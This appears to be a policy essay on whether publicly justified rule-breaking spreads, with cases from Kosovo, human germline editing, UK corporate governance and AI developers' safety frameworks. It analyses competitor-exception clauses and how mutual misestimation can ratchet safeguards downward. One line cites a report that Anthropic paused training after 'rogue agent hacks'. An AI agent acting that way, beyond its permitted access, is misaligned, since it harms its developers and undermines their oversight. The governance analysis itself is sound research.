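On March 24, 1999, NATO began bombing Yugoslavia to stop its forces from attacking and expelling ethnic Albanians in Kosovo, then a province of Serbia. The United Nations Charter allows states to use force in self-defence or with Security Council approval. Yugoslavia had not attacked a NATO member, and Russia and China would have vetoed any resolution approving the war.

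NATO's members explained the bombing in different ways. Littman's *Kosovo* quotes British ministers who insisted that the action was lawful, including the defence secretary, George Robertson, the day after the bombing began. Littman, a barrister, contrasts them with a House of Commons committee that, in his summary, later found the war illegal but "moral". The Independent International Commission on Kosovo, which Sweden's prime minister initiated, reached a similar and better-known verdict in 2000. It called the war illegal because the Security Council had not approved it, but legitimate because diplomacy had failed and the war freed most of Kosovo's people from oppression.

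Some governments worried about imitation from the start. Germany's foreign minister, Klaus Kinkel, told parliament in October 1998 that NATO's decision to threaten force must not become a precedent.

People who say Kosovo did set a precedent may mean either of two events. One is the war, in which states used force without the Security Council's approval. The other came in February 2008, when Kosovo declared independence and the United States and most of the European Union recognised it over Serbia's objections. Russia has cited both, in different ways.

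### Using force without permission

In August 2008 Russian troops invaded Georgia after Georgian forces attacked South Ossetia, a breakaway region where Russia had peacekeepers. Russian officials accused Georgia of genocide, which sounded like NATO's case against Yugoslavia. But at the United Nations Russia formally claimed self-defence, an exception the Charter already contained.

Russian forces took control of Crimea, a Ukrainian peninsula, in early 2014. In his speech on annexing it that March, Vladimir Putin listed NATO's intervention in Serbia and Kosovo alongside the attacks on Afghanistan, Iraq and Libya. According to The Moscow Times' *Putin showing resolve signs Crimean treaty*, he offered them as evidence that Western governments followed "might-makes-right law". He was accusing the West of hypocrisy, not claiming that NATO had created a right to use force that Russia could now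 exercise, and he denied that Russia had invaded.

That difference matters in international law because of an earlier case. In the 1980s the United States armed rebels who were fighting Nicaragua's government and laid mines in Nicaragua's waters. It said it was defending El Salvador. In *Nicaragua v. United States*, the International Court of Justice (1986) rejected this defence, but explained how a state's excuse affects the rule it has broken. If the state appeals to an exception within the rule, the effect is "to confirm rather than to weaken the rule", even when the exception doesn't apply. Claiming a new exception is more dangerous to the rule, because the law may change if other states accept that exception in principle. The judges gave no such weight to American statements that a country's ideology or armaments justified intervention, because these were statements of policy, not legal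 claims.

By this reasoning, Russia's claim of self-defence in 2008 confirmed the ban on force, however bad the claim was. Britain's position in 1999 was riskier because it relied on a humanitarian exception that the Charter doesn't mention. But other states mostly refused to accept it. In 2000 the Group of 77, a bloc of 133 developing countries, rejected any right of humanitarian intervention. When the UN's members agreed in 2005 that the world should protect people from genocide, they left the decision to use force for that purpose with the Security Council.

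The commission may also have helped by calling the war illegal, which withheld the kind of official approval that Justice Jackson had feared in Korematsu. But it also proposed conditions for future interventions that a later government could claim to meet.

However, the International Court of Justice was deciding whether a rule still existed, while the imitation objection is about how often actors break it. States could falsely claim self-defence every year and the rule would still be law. The Court described some checks on such claims. A state that says it is defending another must show that the other state declared itself under attack and asked for help. If a state never reports its action to the Security Council, judges may take this as a sign that it didn't believe its own excuse. These checks make a false claim easier to expose, but they work mainly after the fighting has started.

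The Court had also accepted something like the imitation objection in 1949, in a dispute over British ships that swept Albanian waters for mines without permission. Britain claimed a right to intervene to secure evidence for an international tribunal. The judges rejected the claim, partly because such interventions had led to serious abuses, and partly because in practice only the most powerful states could use the right.

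### Recognising a breakaway state

The United States tried to keep Kosovo's independence from becoming an example. In February 2008 the secretary of state, Condoleezza Rice, listed what made Kosovo special, including the ethnic cleansing there and the long period of UN administration, and said that its independence was not a precedent for any other situation.

Six months later Russia recognised South Ossetia and Abkhazia, two breakaway regions of Georgia. Dmitry Medvedev, then Russia's president, wrote in the Financial Times that after Kosovo it was impossible to tell the Abkhazians and Ossetians that what was good for Kosovo's Albanians was not good for them. He was applying to states the parity argument that Burke Marshall had made about King and Barnett.

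Russia cited Kosovo as a precedent again in 2014. TASS's *Putin says Crimean referendum follows Kosovo precedent* (2014) quotes Putin as saying that Crimea's leaders had relied on a precedent that Western countries "had made with their own hands". The United States still maintained that Kosovo was unique, Barlovac reported from Belgrade, but Putin dismissed this as cynicism. By then, according to RFE/RL, comparisons with Kosovo had become a talking point for Russian politicians.

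In 2009, during a case about Kosovo at the International Court of Justice, the United States argued that a declaration of independence may break a country's own law without breaking international law. The Court ruled the next year that Kosovo's declaration did not violate international law. In a passage reproduced in Highbrow Magazine's *Vladimir Putin, the Crimea, and Double Standards*, Putin read out the American argument and said that the actions of Crimea's people fitted it completely. Rice had tied her case to facts about Kosovo, but Putin borrowed the lawyers' argument, which was about declarations of independence in general.

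Kosovo and Crimea were very different cases. The UN had governed Kosovo for almost nine years before it declared independence, and Kosovo didn't join another country. Crimea voted less than three weeks after Russian troops took control, and Russia annexed it two days later. But Putin didn't need to satisfy Rice's conditions, because no court or government could stop him from making the comparison.

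Russia clearly cited Kosovo as a precedent when it recognised breakaway regions. The precedent made its case easier to argue but didn't spare it much of the penalty. Only a handful of countries followed Russia in recognising Abkhazia and South Ossetia. In 2014 the UN General Assembly declared Crimea's referendum invalid by 100 votes to 11, with 58 abstentions, and the United States and the European Union imposed sanctions.

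The counterfactual test is harder to judge. In 2006, Putin said that if Kosovo could become independent, people would ask why Abkhazia and South Ossetia could not. In April 2008, two months after Kosovo's declaration, he ordered closer official ties with both regions. The timing suggests that Kosovo had some influence. But Russia had supported the two regions since the early 1990s, and it recognised them only after defeating Georgia in a war. Putin's 2006 warning was also partly a threat meant to stop Western countries from recognising Kosovo, and carrying out a threat isn't quite the same as following an example.

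The case is weaker still for Crimea. Ukraine's pro-Russian president had just fled, and Russia feared losing its naval base at the Crimean port of Sevastopol. Putin would probably have acted without the Kosovo precedent and found another argument. Highbrow Magazine points out that Russia continued to refuse to recognise Kosovo, which suggests that the precedent hadn't persuaded it. Like the liberals who posted a tweet once an article gave them cover, Putin could use the argument without believing it.

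### He Jiankui's twins and Denis Rebrikov's plan

In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose genes he had edited when they were embryos. He had tried to disable CCR5, a gene that helps HIV enter cells. The girls could pass the changes on to their own children, and scientists broadly agreed that nobody should attempt heritable editing until they had settled when it would be safe and justified.

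He Jiankui counts as an open deviator only on the looser reading of openness, because he told the public after the birth. A Chinese court later found that his team had forged an ethics approval. But he did offer a public justification in the month he announced the birth, when The CRISPR Journal published five ethical principles by him and his colleagues. One was that doctors should use gene editing only against serious disease and never for vanity. The journal retracted the article within three months because he and his colleagues had not disclosed the experiment.

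The principle was loose enough to cover He's own case. HIV is a serious disease, but the embryos didn't have it. Only the fathers were infected, and the risk of a father infecting his child is minimal.

The following June, Denis Rebrikov, a molecular biologist in Moscow, told the journal Nature that he wanted to produce gene-edited babies too, possibly before the end of the year. *The Russian Threat to Perform Human Germline Editing*, in Biopolitical Times, included a picture of a hand stopping a row of falling dominoes and warned that a second scientist made individuals more likely to override a broad social consensus.

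Rebrikov planned to edit the same gene with the same tool, but he said his version would be safer and easier to justify. In *Russian Biologist Plans More CRISPR-Edited Babies*, Scientific American's reprint of the Nature article, he explained that he would edit embryos only for HIV-positive mothers who did not respond to standard drugs. Their children face a higher risk of infection than the children of infected fathers. Rebrikov used He Jiankui's experiment as a contrast, much as Snowden used Manning's leak.

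His critics thought the improvement was too small. Even a successful edit would leave some routes of infection open, and standard methods couldn't rule out damage elsewhere in the genome. Rebrikov reported, in a journal where he was editor-in-chief, that his technique disabled both copies of the gene more than half the time. He said reviewers didn't know who had written the paper. Jennifer Doudna, who helped invent the editing tool, doubted the result. Rebrikov also said he might go ahead before Russia had clarified its rules, but only if he himself was sure the procedure was safe.

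He Jiankui's example probably made Rebrikov's plan easier in some ways and harder in others. It showed that someone could take the experiment as far as a birth, but it also led to calls for a worldwide moratorium and alerted regulators to the possibility of another attempt. Rebrikov planned to ask three Russian government agencies for approval first, to reduce the chance that anyone would punish him.

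The dates suggest that Rebrikov did not simply imitate He. MIT Technology Review found that Rebrikov had published a report on editing human embryos in October 2018, a month before He's announcement. *Russian geneticist answers challenges to his plan to make gene-edited babies* (Cohen, 2019) says the report described work on CCR5 in embryos that could not develop, and already proposed helping women with HIV who responded poorly to treatment. So Rebrikov took neither the target nor the medical reason from He's announcement, though it may have given him the idea of moving from the laboratory to a pregnancy so soon.

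By October Rebrikov had turned to a different gene and was editing eggs to learn how some deaf couples could have children without a mutation that impairs hearing. Scientific American's *Russian "CRISPR Baby" Scientist Has Started Editing Genes in Human Eggs* reported that he would not implant an edited embryo until regulators approved. That was a retreat from June, when he had said of acting without clear rules, "I think I'm crazy enough to do it." But his reason for editing was now weaker, since deafness, unlike HIV, doesn't threaten a child's life.

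Between June and October, the head of the World Health Organization urged regulators everywhere not to allow such work for the time being, and Russia's health ministry called it premature. *Embattled Russian scientist sharpens plans to create gene-edited babies* (Cohen, 2019) described the widespread condemnation Rebrikov faced at home and abroad, and his visit that autumn to the Russian Academy of Sciences' Institute of Philosophy to confront his critics. No pregnancy from his plan has come to light. The lack of approval is the most likely reason, because Rebrikov himself had made approval his condition, but nobody has shown that it was decisive.

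He Jiankui's prison sentence can't explain the retreat, because the court in Shenzhen didn't impose the three-year term until that December. But his university had dismissed him in January, and Rebrikov could see that China was not going to treat He as a pioneer.

Rebrikov declared his plan in advance, which gave critics and officials time to respond. A Nature editorial reposted by the Center for Genetics and Society contrasted this with the conduct of He, who had worked quietly, although some scientists knew what he was doing and raised no alarm. Rebrikov's case is therefore better evidence about imitators who announce their plans than about those who don't.

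### The British code that lets companies explain

British company law provides many more cases. The UK Corporate Governance Code sets standards for how listed companies run their boards. It recommends, for example, that the chair be independent when appointed and leave after nine years. These standards mainly protect investors' money, so they are safety norms only in a loose sense, but how companies depart from them is unusually well documented.

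Under the "comply or explain" approach, a company may depart from one of the Code's detailed provisions, but the stock exchange listing rules require it to disclose the departure and give its reasons (Flockhart, *Corporate reporting FRC guidance on comply or explain reporting*). A company that does this is using an exception within the rules, so in the terms of the Nicaragua judgment it confirms them. If public justifications were enough to make departures multiply, departures should multiply under a system that invites every large company to publish such justifications each year.

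The Financial Reporting Council (FRC), which maintains the Code, examines the annual reports of about 100 randomly chosen companies each year. The table combines figures from the FRC's *Review of Corporate Governance Reporting* (2024), *Annual Review of Corporate Governance Reporting* (2025) and *Value of UK Corporate Governance Code flexibility highlighted in latest reporting review* (2026).

| Year of review | Companies per 100 that disclosed at least one departure |
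|---|---|
| 2021 | 64 |
| 2022 | 73 |
| 2023 | 63 |
| 2024 | 28 |
| 2025 | 25 |
| 2026 | 39 |

The number of companies departing from the code fell by almost two-thirds between 2022 and 2025. The FRC attributes the large drop in 2024 mainly to one provision, which says executives' pension contributions should be in line with those of other staff. Many companies had signed more generous contracts with their executives and needed time to replace those contracts. Investors pressed them to do so by the end of 2022. By 2025 only three companies in the sample explained a departure from this provision, and the accounting firm Grant Thornton found alignment almost universal. The practice nearly disappeared even though executives had been able to read one another's published reasons for keeping a larger pension for several years.

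The rise to 39 is harder to interpret. The 2026 review was the first under a new version of the Code, so the FRC was measuring companies against slightly different rules. The sample also changes every year. With random samples of 100, the margin of error on the 14-point increase is about 13 points, so the true rise could be very small. The most common departures concerned the chair's independence, the chair's tenure and reviews of the board's performance. The FRC welcomed the increase as a sign that companies were using the Code's flexibility.

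### How good the explanations were

Many explanations were poor. In 2024 the FRC found companies that gave no reason, explained one departure but not another, or promised to put things right without saying what had gone wrong. Several companies said they had kept a chair for more than nine years because of the chair's valuable experience. The FRC objected that any board member should have experience, so this didn't explain why the company needed that particular person for longer. Almost any company could also copy that reason word for word. A review the year before had also criticised boilerplate, according to FM Magazine's *UK FRC*.

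A good explanation is harder to reuse because it depends on facts about one company. In 2025 the FRC gave as a model one company's explanation for departing from the rule that an outsider should help review the board every three years. The company said its outside review had been due in 2021, but so many directors had changed since then that a review would have been of little use. It described the internal reviews it had held instead and said when it would decide on the next one. Few other companies could truthfully say the same. But this company had found a reason to postpone the review year after year, so even a specific and honest explanation doesn't guarantee that a temporary departure will end.

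In 2024 the FRC found a small number of companies that had broken a provision without disclosing it, though far fewer than the year before. Companies told the FRC they worried that shareholders would vote against them if they explained a departure. That fear may discourage careless departures, but it also gives companies a reason to hide the ones they make. The table counts only companies that disclosed their departures.

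### Whether the departures spread

The total number of departures fell, but that doesn't rule out copying. Some companies may have followed others in keeping a long-serving chair while many more were fixing their pension contracts. Because the FRC draws a new sample each year, its figures can't show whether a company departed after a competitor did. A researcher would have to follow the same companies over time, and could check whether a company became more likely to depart after one of its directors had sat on the board of another company that had departed.

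In a 2025 analysis of 216 large companies, Grant Thornton found that only 43% of energy companies and 43% of basic materials companies complied fully, well behind sectors such as financial services. Companies in a sector watch one another, so copying could produce this pattern. But they also have similar problems, which could lead them to the same departure independently.

The tests show little sign of imitation in the typical departure. The FRC asks for reasons specific to the company, so a company gains nothing by citing another. Departures from the rules on who sits on the audit and pay committees were usually temporary and often followed a director's sudden resignation. Those departures would have happened whatever other companies did. The weak excuse about a chair's experience is the most likely to have been copied, because each company that uses it without losing a vote makes it look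 safer for the next.

### What went with copying and what with containment

The clearest difference between the cases is whether anyone could stop or punish the follower. Russia has nuclear weapons and a veto in the Security Council, so other states could make its acts harder but couldn't forbid them. NATO's governments and He Jiankui both offered reasons that others could adapt, but Rebrikov needed approval from regulators, who could refuse it, and he had a career and a clinic to protect. A British company chair who stays too long can lose the shareholders' support.

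The generality of the first actor's reasons also mattered. The American argument about declarations of independence could be used for Crimea as well as Kosovo, whereas a company that has just lost two directors has an excuse that doesn't apply to a company that hasn't. Temporary reasons are safer still, because the deviation ends when the reason does. The pension departures disappeared as the contracts behind them ended, but a legal argument has no similar time limit.

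Simply announcing that a case is unique seems to have achieved very little. Rice's list of special circumstances was specific and mostly accurate, but Russia ignored it. The disclaimers look more successful in the law on the use of force, but the other states also rejected the new exception, and they would probably have done so without Kinkel's warning.

Penalising the first actor may discourage imitation, though the evidence is mixed. He Jiankui lost his post and was then imprisoned, and nobody has openly repeated his gene-editing experiment to the point of a birth. No NATO government faced a legal penalty for the 1999 war, since the International Court of Justice dismissed Yugoslavia's cases against NATO members for lack of jurisdiction. Russia was diplomatically isolated over its recognition of Abkhazia and South Ossetia, yet it annexed Crimea less than six years later.

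These comparisons rest on very few cases, which differ in many ways besides how the first actor behaved, including how much others want to imitate it. A government can gain territory by copying a favourable argument about secession, but few scientists want to risk their careers on an edited embryo, and few companies gain much from skipping a board review. Where the reward is small, even weak rules may be enough to limit imitation.

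## Exceptions written into AI developers' safety frameworks

Releasing a powerful AI model a few months early can be very valuable, so some developers have stated in advance how a rival's conduct could change their own safety requirements. A developer that uses such a clause still releases a model with weaker protection than it would otherwise require, and competitors can copy both the clause's wording and the decision to use it.

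### METR's proposal: admit that it isn't safe

In its 2023 post on responsible scaling policies, METR suggested a clause for developers who feared that incautious rivals would overtake them. The clause would let a developer keep scaling (making its AI systems more capable) if it believed that other developers' scaling posed unacceptably high risks and it had exhausted other ways to prevent them, including campaigning hard for regulation. The developer would also have to keep working with governments on immediate limits that would bind all developers, including itself.

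The developer would have to tell its employees, its board and state authorities that it was using the clause and that its scaling was no longer safe. It would also have to make clear that AI systems, including its own, already posed a catastrophic risk.

This admission is the most useful part of the proposal because it makes the clause unattractive to a company that only wants an excuse. A company that wants to sell a model has strong reasons not to tell officials that the model could contribute to a catastrophe, since they might restrict it. The developer also doesn't claim that its conduct meets the normal standard, so the clause resembles Oren Gross's model, in which an official openly breaks the law and then answers for it.

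The other conditions are weaker. The developer decides for itself when it has exhausted the alternatives, as with Rawls's requirement to try legal means first. METR set no limit on how far protections could fall, although it expected testing to continue. It also did not require the developer to tell the public, so competitors might learn about the decision only from a leak.

Anthropic adopted a milder version in October 2024. A footnote in its policy allowed it to consider lowering its required safeguards if another developer passed a capability threshold, or was about to, without equivalent protections. If it lowered them, Anthropic would acknowledge the overall risk from AI systems, including its own, and press the US government to regulate, but it didn't have to try this before lowering the safeguards.

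### OpenAI's conditions for responding to a rival

The clause in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 is more detailed. It applies if another developer develops or releases a system with High or Critical capability without safeguards comparable to OpenAI's. OpenAI must "rigorously confirm" that this has happened. It may then adjust the safeguards it requires in the same area of capability, so a rival's poor protection against cyberattacks wouldn't justify weaker protection against biological weapons. It must also meet three conditions:

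- OpenAI must assess that the adjustment doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, which it defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.
- It must publicly acknowledge the adjustment.
- It must keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's and share information to validate this claim. The stated purpose is to avoid a race to the bottom.

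OpenAI's announcement of the framework, *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), summarises the clause more narrowly, mentioning only a rival that releases a high-risk system. The wider trigger in the framework itself is harder to confirm, because outsiders can test a released model but may know about an unreleased one only from leaks or its maker's boasts.

A developer using METR's clause would say that going ahead is dangerous, while one using OpenAI's would say that it adds little danger. A company and its competitors would find the second statement much easier to make. OpenAI also doesn't have to exhaust other options first. However, its clause requires a public announcement and a comparison with the rival, which METR's proposal does not.

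The condition about overall risk could fail if several developers used it. If ten developers each raised the total risk by 2%, each could reasonably call its own increase too small to be meaningful, but together they would raise the risk by about 22%. The clause doesn't specify a baseline, so each developer could measure its increase against a level of risk that earlier developers had already raised.

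Rivals' behaviour can also influence OpenAI when it does not invoke the clause. When the company's Safety Advisory Group judges whether a model's safeguards are sufficient, it considers the baseline risk from other developers' models, so it might accept weaker safeguards in an ordinary review if rivals have already released dangerous models. OpenAI has no duty in such a review to stay stricter than a rival. It promises to publish its reasoning for major releases, but it may summarise or redact that reasoning.

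The framework requires OpenAI to halt development of a Critical model until it has specified safeguards that would meet the Critical standard. A rival with a Critical model can trigger the clause, but the text leaves unclear whether OpenAI could then skip the halt.

This question became practical in September 2026, when OpenAI announced that Astra was its first model to reach a Critical threshold, in cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* called for stronger safeguards and still linked to the April 2025 framework. OpenAI had announced a rewrite of that framework in August, but four weeks after the Astra announcement it was still working on a framework to codify its newer practices, according to its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. The 2025 clause therefore seems to have remained in force.

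OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, a separate document it wrote to meet its legal duties, may restrict how it can use the clause. Under this framework, OpenAI doesn't deploy a model whose remaining risk is above an acceptable level unless it adds protections that sufficiently reduce the risk. The rule has no exception for what rivals do. OpenAI must also record why it considers the risk acceptable and what foreseeable conditions might undermine that justification. That record would make it easier to notice when a temporary reason has expired. But OpenAI decides what level is acceptable, so it could relax both standards together.

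### Exceptions hidden in a threshold

A framework's definition of dangerous capability can make allowance for rivals even without an escape clause. In the version that METR compared in December 2025, Meta based its thresholds on how far frontier AI would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario. If a rival released a model that could guide a small group through making a biological weapon, and Meta then built an equally capable one, Meta could argue that its model didn't uniquely enable anything and so fell below the threshold. Meta wouldn't have to confirm anything about the rival's safeguards, announce an exception or remain stricter than the rival.

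The phrase might instead refer to what AI makes possible compared with books and search engines. On that reading, a rival's release wouldn't change Meta's threshold. Meta also promises to stop development if a model reaches the critical threshold and the company can't reduce the risk, but the promise applies only once Meta decides that the model has reached that threshold.

OpenAI and Google DeepMind avoid this ambiguity in biology by using fixed comparisons. OpenAI measures how much a model helps a novice compared with the tools available in 2021, and Google DeepMind uses a baseline without generative AI. Neither company can therefore claim that a model has fallen below the threshold just because a competitor released a similar one. A company that wants to rely on the competitor's release needs another argument, which outsiders are more likely to notice.

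xAI's framework outlined thresholds and procedures that the company "may utilize", which is so permissive that an exception would hardly be necessary. METR found that xAI gave conditions for halting a release but none for halting development, whereas Google DeepMind and Meta gave both.

Signatories to the EU Code of Practice have to define measurable tiers of risk, including at least one that their model hasn't reached, so they must describe in advance what a more dangerous model would look like. A signatory that cited a rival's recklessness to help justify its criteria for acceptable risk would have to defend that reasoning to a regulator.

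### What Anthropic promises about its competitors

In February 2026 Anthropic replaced its policy with version 3.0, a change that critics disputed. Anthropic said its previous policy had committed it to reducing its own models' risk to acceptable levels whatever other developers did. This slightly overstates the difference between the two policies, because the 2024 footnote had already made an allowance for rivals. Anthropic argued that if one developer paused while others went ahead without strong protections, the least careful developers would set the pace. It acknowledged that this had not yet happened.

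The policy now separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry. The unconditional part includes maintaining or improving its existing protections against helping novices make biological or chemical weapons, such as filters and access controls. The developer in the running example, which releases a model before its filters are ready, couldn't cite this part as an excuse. Anthropic says it can't follow the more demanding industry recommendations on its own.

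Appendix A states what Anthropic will do in certain competitive situations. The table is based on version 3.4, effective July 8, 2026, which Anthropic (2026) still listed as current on December 2. The first two rows are promises in the appendix, and the last two are cases the appendix does not cover.

| What Anthropic knows about its competitors | Whether it promises to delay |
|---|---|
| Clear evidence that none will soon develop a highly capable model | Yes, as needed until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or no longer believes it has a significant lead |
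| Strong evidence that all those with such a model, or close to one, can make strong safety arguments | Yes, as needed until its own protections match or exceed theirs, as far as it can tell |
| At least one close competitor has weak protections | No |
| It can't tell how good a close competitor's protections are | No |

Anthropic also makes a promise that resembles Amodei's "race to the top". If it has strong evidence that a competitor has a significantly better protection, and it could match that protection at similar or lower cost, it will make a significant effort to do so. It won't necessarily delay a model in the meantime.

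OpenAI and Anthropic treat uncertainty about competitors' safeguards in opposite ways. OpenAI's clause lets it relax its own safeguards only if it can confirm that a rival's are poor, while Anthropic's promise to delay applies only if it can establish that its close competitors' safeguards are good. Companies usually know little about one another's security, so this difference could matter more than either policy's list of conditions.

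Anthropic's promise for when it is ahead can also expire because keeping the promise can use up the lead. If Anthropic has a six-month lead and stops for six months to improve its safeguards while everyone else keeps working, it loses the lead. It is then allowed to resume even if it still has no strong argument that its model is safe.

Anthropic must explain itself in some of the cases that Appendix A leaves out. Every three to six months, it publishes a Risk Report on the dangers of its models and whether the benefits justify them. If it finds that AI systems like its own pose a high risk across the industry, but goes ahead partly because its contribution to that risk is relatively small, it must compare its capabilities and safeguards with its competitors' in the report. It must also set out the benefits of continuing and describe what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation.

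If this argument plays a major role, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps oversee the company, must approve the report along with the chief executive and the officer in charge of the policy. Anthropic also promises to acknowledge when its models pose significant risks in absolute terms, even if its share of the total risk is small. This preserves part of METR's admission, but Anthropic doesn't have to exhaust other options first.

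For smaller changes, the policy works somewhat like the British comply-or-explain system. Anthropic must either keep to the protections described in a Risk Report or track and report noteworthy deviations. It usually reports them in the next Risk Report, so readers may learn about a deviation months after it began. Anthropic should also try hard to ensure that lasting changes don't significantly increase the risk.

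Anthropic also defines when the first two promises take effect. A model counts as highly capable if it crosses the policy's threshold for automated AI research. The threshold is met if Anthropic's models can replace all its research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or if AI progress has doubled in pace, plausibly because of automation, and seems likely to accelerate further. Anthropic revised this threshold in April and again in July 2026. It published its reasons, and a new kind of risk is hard to define, but being able to revise the threshold gives the company some control over when its promises apply.

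In November 2026 Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) pointed out that a day earlier Anthropic had said its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it called that assessment uncertain. Appendix A refers to highly capable models, so it isn't clear whether its promises now apply. Anthropic said it was still evaluating the implications.

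The appendix doesn't limit how cautious Anthropic may be. Since April, the policy has stated that the company may consider pausing even when none of the listed situations applies. Anthropic later halted training of some unreleased models for several weeks after security incidents, as Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*. It also delayed its next model by six weeks, to January 2027, according to Constantin (2026) in *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*. But competitors can't count on a company to be more careful than its promises require.

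### How "stay stricter than the rival" can still lead downwards

If everyone measured safeguards correctly, two developers could never undercut each other while each stayed stricter than the other. The following example uses invented numbers to show what happens when they measure incorrectly.

Two hypothetical developers both have safeguards at level 8 on some scale. Each may relax its safeguards, but only to half a point above the level it perceives in the other. If both perceive correctly, both stay at 8, because each would have to be at 8.5 or higher to use the exception.

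Now suppose each underrates the other by one point and relaxes as far as the rule allows. Both act at the same time in each round.

| Round | True level of both | Level each perceives in the other | Lowest level each may choose next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 8.0 | 7.0 | 7.5 |
| 1 | 7.5 | 6.5 | 7.0 |
| 2 | 7.0 | 6.0 | 6.5 |
| 3 | 6.5 | 5.5 | 6.0 |
| 4 | 6.0 | 5.0 | 5.5 |

Each developer believes it is half a point stricter than its rival, but both become less strict every round. Each drop equals the error minus the required margin, here 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 points. Both would reach zero after 16 rounds. A one-point margin would prevent the decline, but an error of 1.2 points would restart it.

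If both developers use the same margin, the slide continues when their errors add up to more than twice that margin, even if the errors are unequal. Suppose the margin is 0.5 points, and the first developer underrates its rival by 1.5 points while the second makes no error. The first moves from 8 to 7. The second correctly rates it at 7 and may drop to 7.5. The first perceives that as 6, so it moves to 6.5. A developer that rates its rival accurately and follows the rule exactly can therefore still take part in the slide.

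Random mistakes can have the same effect, because a developer may relax its safeguards if it underestimates how strict a rival is, but overestimating only means that it may not relax them. The rule would work better if a developer also had to tighten its safeguards when a later estimate showed that the rival was stricter than it had thought. OpenAI's promise to "keep" its safeguards more protective might require this, but the clause sets no schedule for checking again.

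Real companies don't have to use every permission, and other conditions might stop them. A fixed minimum of 7 would stop the decline at 7. OpenAI's condition on overall risk could work similarly if the company compared each change with the original situation. If it compared each change only with the previous round, it might approve a series of small increases in risk that added up to a large one. Safeguards also can't be ranked on a single scale. One developer might have better filters and the other better protection against theft, so each could honestly call itself stricter.

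Companies are also more likely to underestimate a rival's protections than to overestimate them. A developer knows about all its own protections but only some of its rival's, because publishing the details of filters and security can help attackers. It may also want to release its own model, and a low estimate of the rival's protections would help justify that. The information that OpenAI promises to share could correct such mistakes if it is detailed enough and the rival believes it.

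### Who could check

Published frameworks don't give outsiders enough detail to compare safeguards. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a forum critique of the 2025 framework, calls OpenAI's High standard "super vague" and considers it impossible to evaluate OpenAI's security from the principles listed. A rival trying to check whether OpenAI's safeguards were more protective would have the same difficulty.

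Training is even harder to observe. Anthropic argued in June 2026 that a credible slowdown would need several leading developers, in several countries, to stop under the same conditions and verify that the others had stopped. According to Quartz (2026), it said training runs are "far easier to conceal than missile silos". This is a reason to doubt that companies can confirm much about unreleased models. OpenAI's clause requires such confirmation, and Anthropic would often need it before its own promises took effect.

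Anthropic's policy requires an external review when a Risk Report covers a highly capable model and has redactions that prevent readers of the public version from meaningfully judging whether to agree with it. The Long-Term Benefit Trust can request a review at other times, and it approves the reviewers. Reviewers must know how tests for dangerous abilities can mislead, have no financial interest in Anthropic and have reasons to be candid. A firm whose survival depends entirely on Anthropic and similar companies wouldn't qualify.

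Anthropic's outside reviewers receive a report with almost no redactions within a week of the board receiving it. Anthropic asks them to publish their comments within 30 days, including any disagreement with its redactions. They may criticise the company but not disclose confidential information, and they can't stop a release. About once a year, another outside party checks whether Anthropic followed the main procedures in its safety policy, but doesn't judge whether its decisions were good.

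Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, said that the pace of AI progress at the company had increased by less than a factor of two, which put it below the threshold. METR, which reviewed the private version, calculated from its figures that the factor was 1.97, according to Zinner. Readers of the public report couldn't have told how close the company was to the threshold.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the models in use on July 15 was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. Most researchers involved at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking they had not. Anthropic could redact non-public information from the review, but METR could disclose whether it had done so and whether any findings depended significantly on the redacted material.

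The review appeared on November 5, five days before Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold. Anthropic's redactions had kept METR from publishing the company's forecasts for future models, so outsiders couldn't assess the expectations behind that decision. In the same report, Claude reviews one of the risk assessments, but Claude is Anthropic's own model, so its review can't replace an outsider's.

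Determining whether one company is stricter than another requires examining both, so a review of one company's report isn't enough. Amodei has proposed embedded evaluators, outside experts who work within a developer with access similar to an employee's. Anthropic committed to this unilaterally and has begun working with some evaluators, and a White House accord has advocated similar steps across the industry.

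Even a single developer could help by letting in evaluators, if its rivals trusted the evaluators' reports. In the illustration, each developer underrated the other by one point. The slide continued because the total error of two points was more than twice the half-point margin. If evaluators showed one developer's true level to its rival, the total error would fall to one point. The open developer, still underrating its rival, would drop from 8 to 7.5. The rival would correctly see 7.5 and have to stay at 8, and neither could go lower.

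## Whether AI developers have copied each other's departures

Anthropic published the first safety framework for AI in September 2023 and dropped the framework's best-known promise in February 2026. It had committed to pause training or delay a release whenever its models' capabilities exceeded the protections the policy required. It no longer implied that it would do this if competitors kept going. Few departures by an AI developer should have been easier to copy, because Anthropic had a reputation for caution, it published its reasons, and many rivals had modelled their own frameworks on its policy.

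### What Anthropic gave up, and why

Anthropic gave three main reasons when it released version 3.0 on February 24. First, its capability thresholds had proved vaguer than it expected. Its models passed the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the results didn't prove that the risk was high. A longer laboratory trial was also ambiguous, and developers have more powerful models by the time such trials finish. Second, the federal government had turned its attention from safety to competitiveness. Third, some of the protections planned for future models looked out of reach for a single company. The research institute RAND had judged that stopping the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible".

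Anthropic could have technically kept its promise by defining those future protections loosely enough to meet easily. It said that doing so would undermine the spirit of the policy, and that it preferred to rewrite the policy before its models reached the higher levels.

Williams and Freund's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organisation GovAI, found that Anthropic had weakened its promises about the future but hadn't lowered any protection already in place. Under the old policy, Anthropic started from strong protections and could lower them if competitors didn't match them. It now starts from weaker protections and raises them if competitors do the same or if it has a clear lead.

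The change was a revision rather than a deviation, since Anthropic's board approved the new text and it replaced the old one. Many people still saw it as a broken promise, and other companies could copy a revision as easily as a deviation.

### Karnofsky's defence

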